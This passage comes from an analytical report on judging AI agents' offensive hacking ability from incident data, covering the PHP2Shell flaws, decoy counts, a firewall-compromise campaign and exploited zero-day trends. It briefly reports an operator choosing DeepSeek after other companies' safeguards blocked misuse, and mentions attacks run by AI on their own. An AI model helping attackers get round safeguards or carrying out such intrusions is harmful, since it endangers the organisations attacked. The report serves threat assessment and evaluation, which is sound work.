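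Early reports can also be wrong. In October, The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) described an attack on a European government body as showing signs of agentic AI and using two new flaws in PHP. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had connected the attack to those flaws on 23 October. Two days later it withdrew the connection because it couldn't confirm how the attackers had got in. The break-in still counted as an incident, but no longer as an attack through the PHP flaws.

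### The PHP flaws as a natural experiment

These flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, come closer than most incidents to a controlled test. Everyone learned of them at about the same time, on 21 October, and more than 22.6 million exposed installations were potentially vulnerable (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*). Many people tried to exploit them with AI. Jake Knott of the security firm watchTowr described the industry as "throwing their token budgets at PHP2Shell". Several organisations run decoy servers, which record failed attempts that incident reports miss.

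| Latest date | What the count covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October | Attempts seen by Cloudflare, which protects many websites | Millions |
| 25 October | Internet addresses sending attempts to CrowdSec's sensors | 1,187 |
| 26 October | Requests recorded by a threat intelligence lab in Delft | More than 50,000 |
| 26 October | Successes on one researcher's decoys | 35 |
| 29 October | Successful exploitations seen by GreyNoise | At least 6 |
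| 30 October | WordPress sites known to be compromised | 0 |

Attempts far outnumbered successes. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful attack by 22 October. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) found that no public exploit worked reliably on a default installation, even after hundreds of supposed exploits had appeared. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* explains that the 35 successes were against decoys the researcher had deliberately made easy to exploit. They show that attackers had code that could work, but not that it worked on ordinary servers.

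Dividing the successes by the attempts does not give the agents' success rate, because one faulty script can send thousands of requests, nobody knows which requests came from agents, and different organisations may have recorded the same attackers.

The lack of mass exploitation also does not show that a reliable exploit was out of reach. SC Media UK reports that the head of the security firm Trail of Bits described a "production-grade" exploit that his company had built but not released, and that worked on standard configurations. Attackers may have needed more time or better models, and AI companies' safeguards may have kept some of them from using the best models. The operator in the July campaign chose DeepSeek because other companies' safeguards had blocked similar misuse. Many organisations also installed the fix quickly or took systems offline, which left fewer vulnerable servers for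 later attempts.

An earlier WordPress flaw makes the PHP result even harder to interpret as a measure of AI ability. ELLIO's *wp2shell in the Wild* reports that mass exploitation began less than 48 hours after a fix was released on 17 July. ELLIO recorded more than 11,500 sessions on 700 of its decoys. Models were generally better in October than in July, yet attackers did worse. The most likely reason is that the PHP flaws were harder to exploit, so the number of victims in any one month depends heavily on which flaws become public.

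### A campaign with a denominator

The most serious known attack through the PHP flaws targeted firewalls rather than ordinary websites. Dream Research's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers* (2026) describes how a suspected Chinese group combined the flaws with one in Linux to take over the firewalls. The attackers' files recorded how they had narrowed down their targets, information that incident reports almost never include. The figures in the table come from Greig's *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (2026), which counts 24 compromised firewalls, while Dream Research counts 25 servers.

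| Stage | Firewalls | Compromised, as a share of this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Found on the internet | About 19,000 | 0.13% |
| After the first selection | About 5,000 | 0.5% |
| On the final target list | 240 | 10% |
| Compromised | 24 | |

The 10% figure is the closest to a success rate, assuming the group tried every firewall on its list. A 10% success rate would be plenty for an attacker with hundreds of targets. But the group had already selected firewalls that matched its exploit, so we can infer little from the rate about companies in general. The number of break-ins is also a poor measure of the damage, because on 22 of the 24 firewalls the group only left itself a way back in. It went further only on the two that belonged to an environment linked to the US government.

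It is also unclear how much AI contributed. Dream Research found AI tools installed on the attackers' server but had no direct evidence that the tools had written the exploit or the scripts. It inferred AI assistance from the style and consistency of the code, and didn't consider the operation fully autonomous. The 10% is therefore the success rate of a prepared group that probably had some help from AI, and an agent working alone might do much worse.

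Decoys would probably have missed this campaign because the group chose firewalls by product, version and country instead of trying every server it could find. Decoys are good at counting indiscriminate attackers, who are also the most likely to use broken exploits. Data from decoys could therefore make attackers as a whole look less capable than the dangerous ones are.

Reports since October have confirmed the campaign but revealed no wider attacks. Jones (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell*, reports that Palo Alto Networks confirmed attacks on a small number of its customers' firewalls. In late November, Arghire (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks Patches Fragnesia Flaw Used to Root Firewalls*, still put the campaign at 25 servers. By 3 December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the industry had overreacted. Some attackers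 may still be hiding in networks they entered in October, but the mass attack that many people expected was still not visible six weeks later.

### Newly discovered flaws and exploited zero-days

The PHP flaws were among several that AI helped find that autumn, and some people in the industry called the month "Black October". A surge in recorded flaws is evidence that AI is good at finding them, one of the skills an attacker needs. It doesn't show that attackers are finding more, because defenders also search for flaws and are much more likely to report them.

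The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit is no better as a measure of danger, because it can stay the same or fall while the threat grows. Suppose researchers record 10,000 flaws in one year and attackers exploit 100 of them, or 1%. If researchers record 20,000 the next year and the share stays at 1%, attackers have exploited twice as many flaws. If attackers exploit 100 again, the share falls to 0.5% even though they are just as active.

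Exploited zero-days are more informative because attackers have used every flaw in the count. Otto reports that Google counted an average of 8 a month in 2025, 11 a month earlier in 2026 and 22 in August. If they occurred independently at a steady rate of 11 a month, about 0.2% of months would have at least 22. The real probability is higher because Google drew attention to an unusually high month and one group may use several zero-days together. Chance is still unlikely to explain the whole increase.

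AI may have caused much of the increase, but the total includes zero-days that people found without AI. Better detection would also raise the count, since a zero-day is counted only after someone notices an attack. Even a doubling caused entirely by AI wouldn't show that agents had become better at moving through a network or avoiding detection.

### Capability, motive, opportunity and defence

The number of successful attacks depends on an agent's ability, but also on whether someone wants to attack, whether vulnerable targets exist, and whether defenders stop the attack. The table lists what each count mainly reflects.

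| Count | Mainly reflects | Main complication |
|---|---|---|
| 25 reported attacks that AI ran on its own | Capability and motive | Some may have failed |
| Rise from 80 to 177 reported attacks | Motive and reporting | Agents also make attacks cheaper |
| Millions of attempts on PHP | Motive | One script can send thousands |
| 22.6 million exposed installations | Opportunity | Many may be hard to exploit |
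| 35 successes on decoys | Capability | The decoys were unusually easy targets |
| No known WordPress break-ins through the PHP flaws | Capability and defence | Quiet break-ins would be missing |
| 22 exploited zero-days in a month | Capability and detection | People find zero-days too |

Miessler's second site lists 154 open-source AI scaffolds for attacking systems and records which ones attackers have used. The count mostly measures opportunity, since anyone can download these scaffolds, but an effective scaffold also makes the same model more capable.

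Incident totals can raise the minimum that evaluators should assume agents can do, but they can't set a maximum. One well-documented success proves that an agent could do something at least once, whatever the motives or defences involved. A month without known break-ins may mean that agents are weak, but it may also mean that strong agents faced patched servers or that their operators had no interest in those servers.
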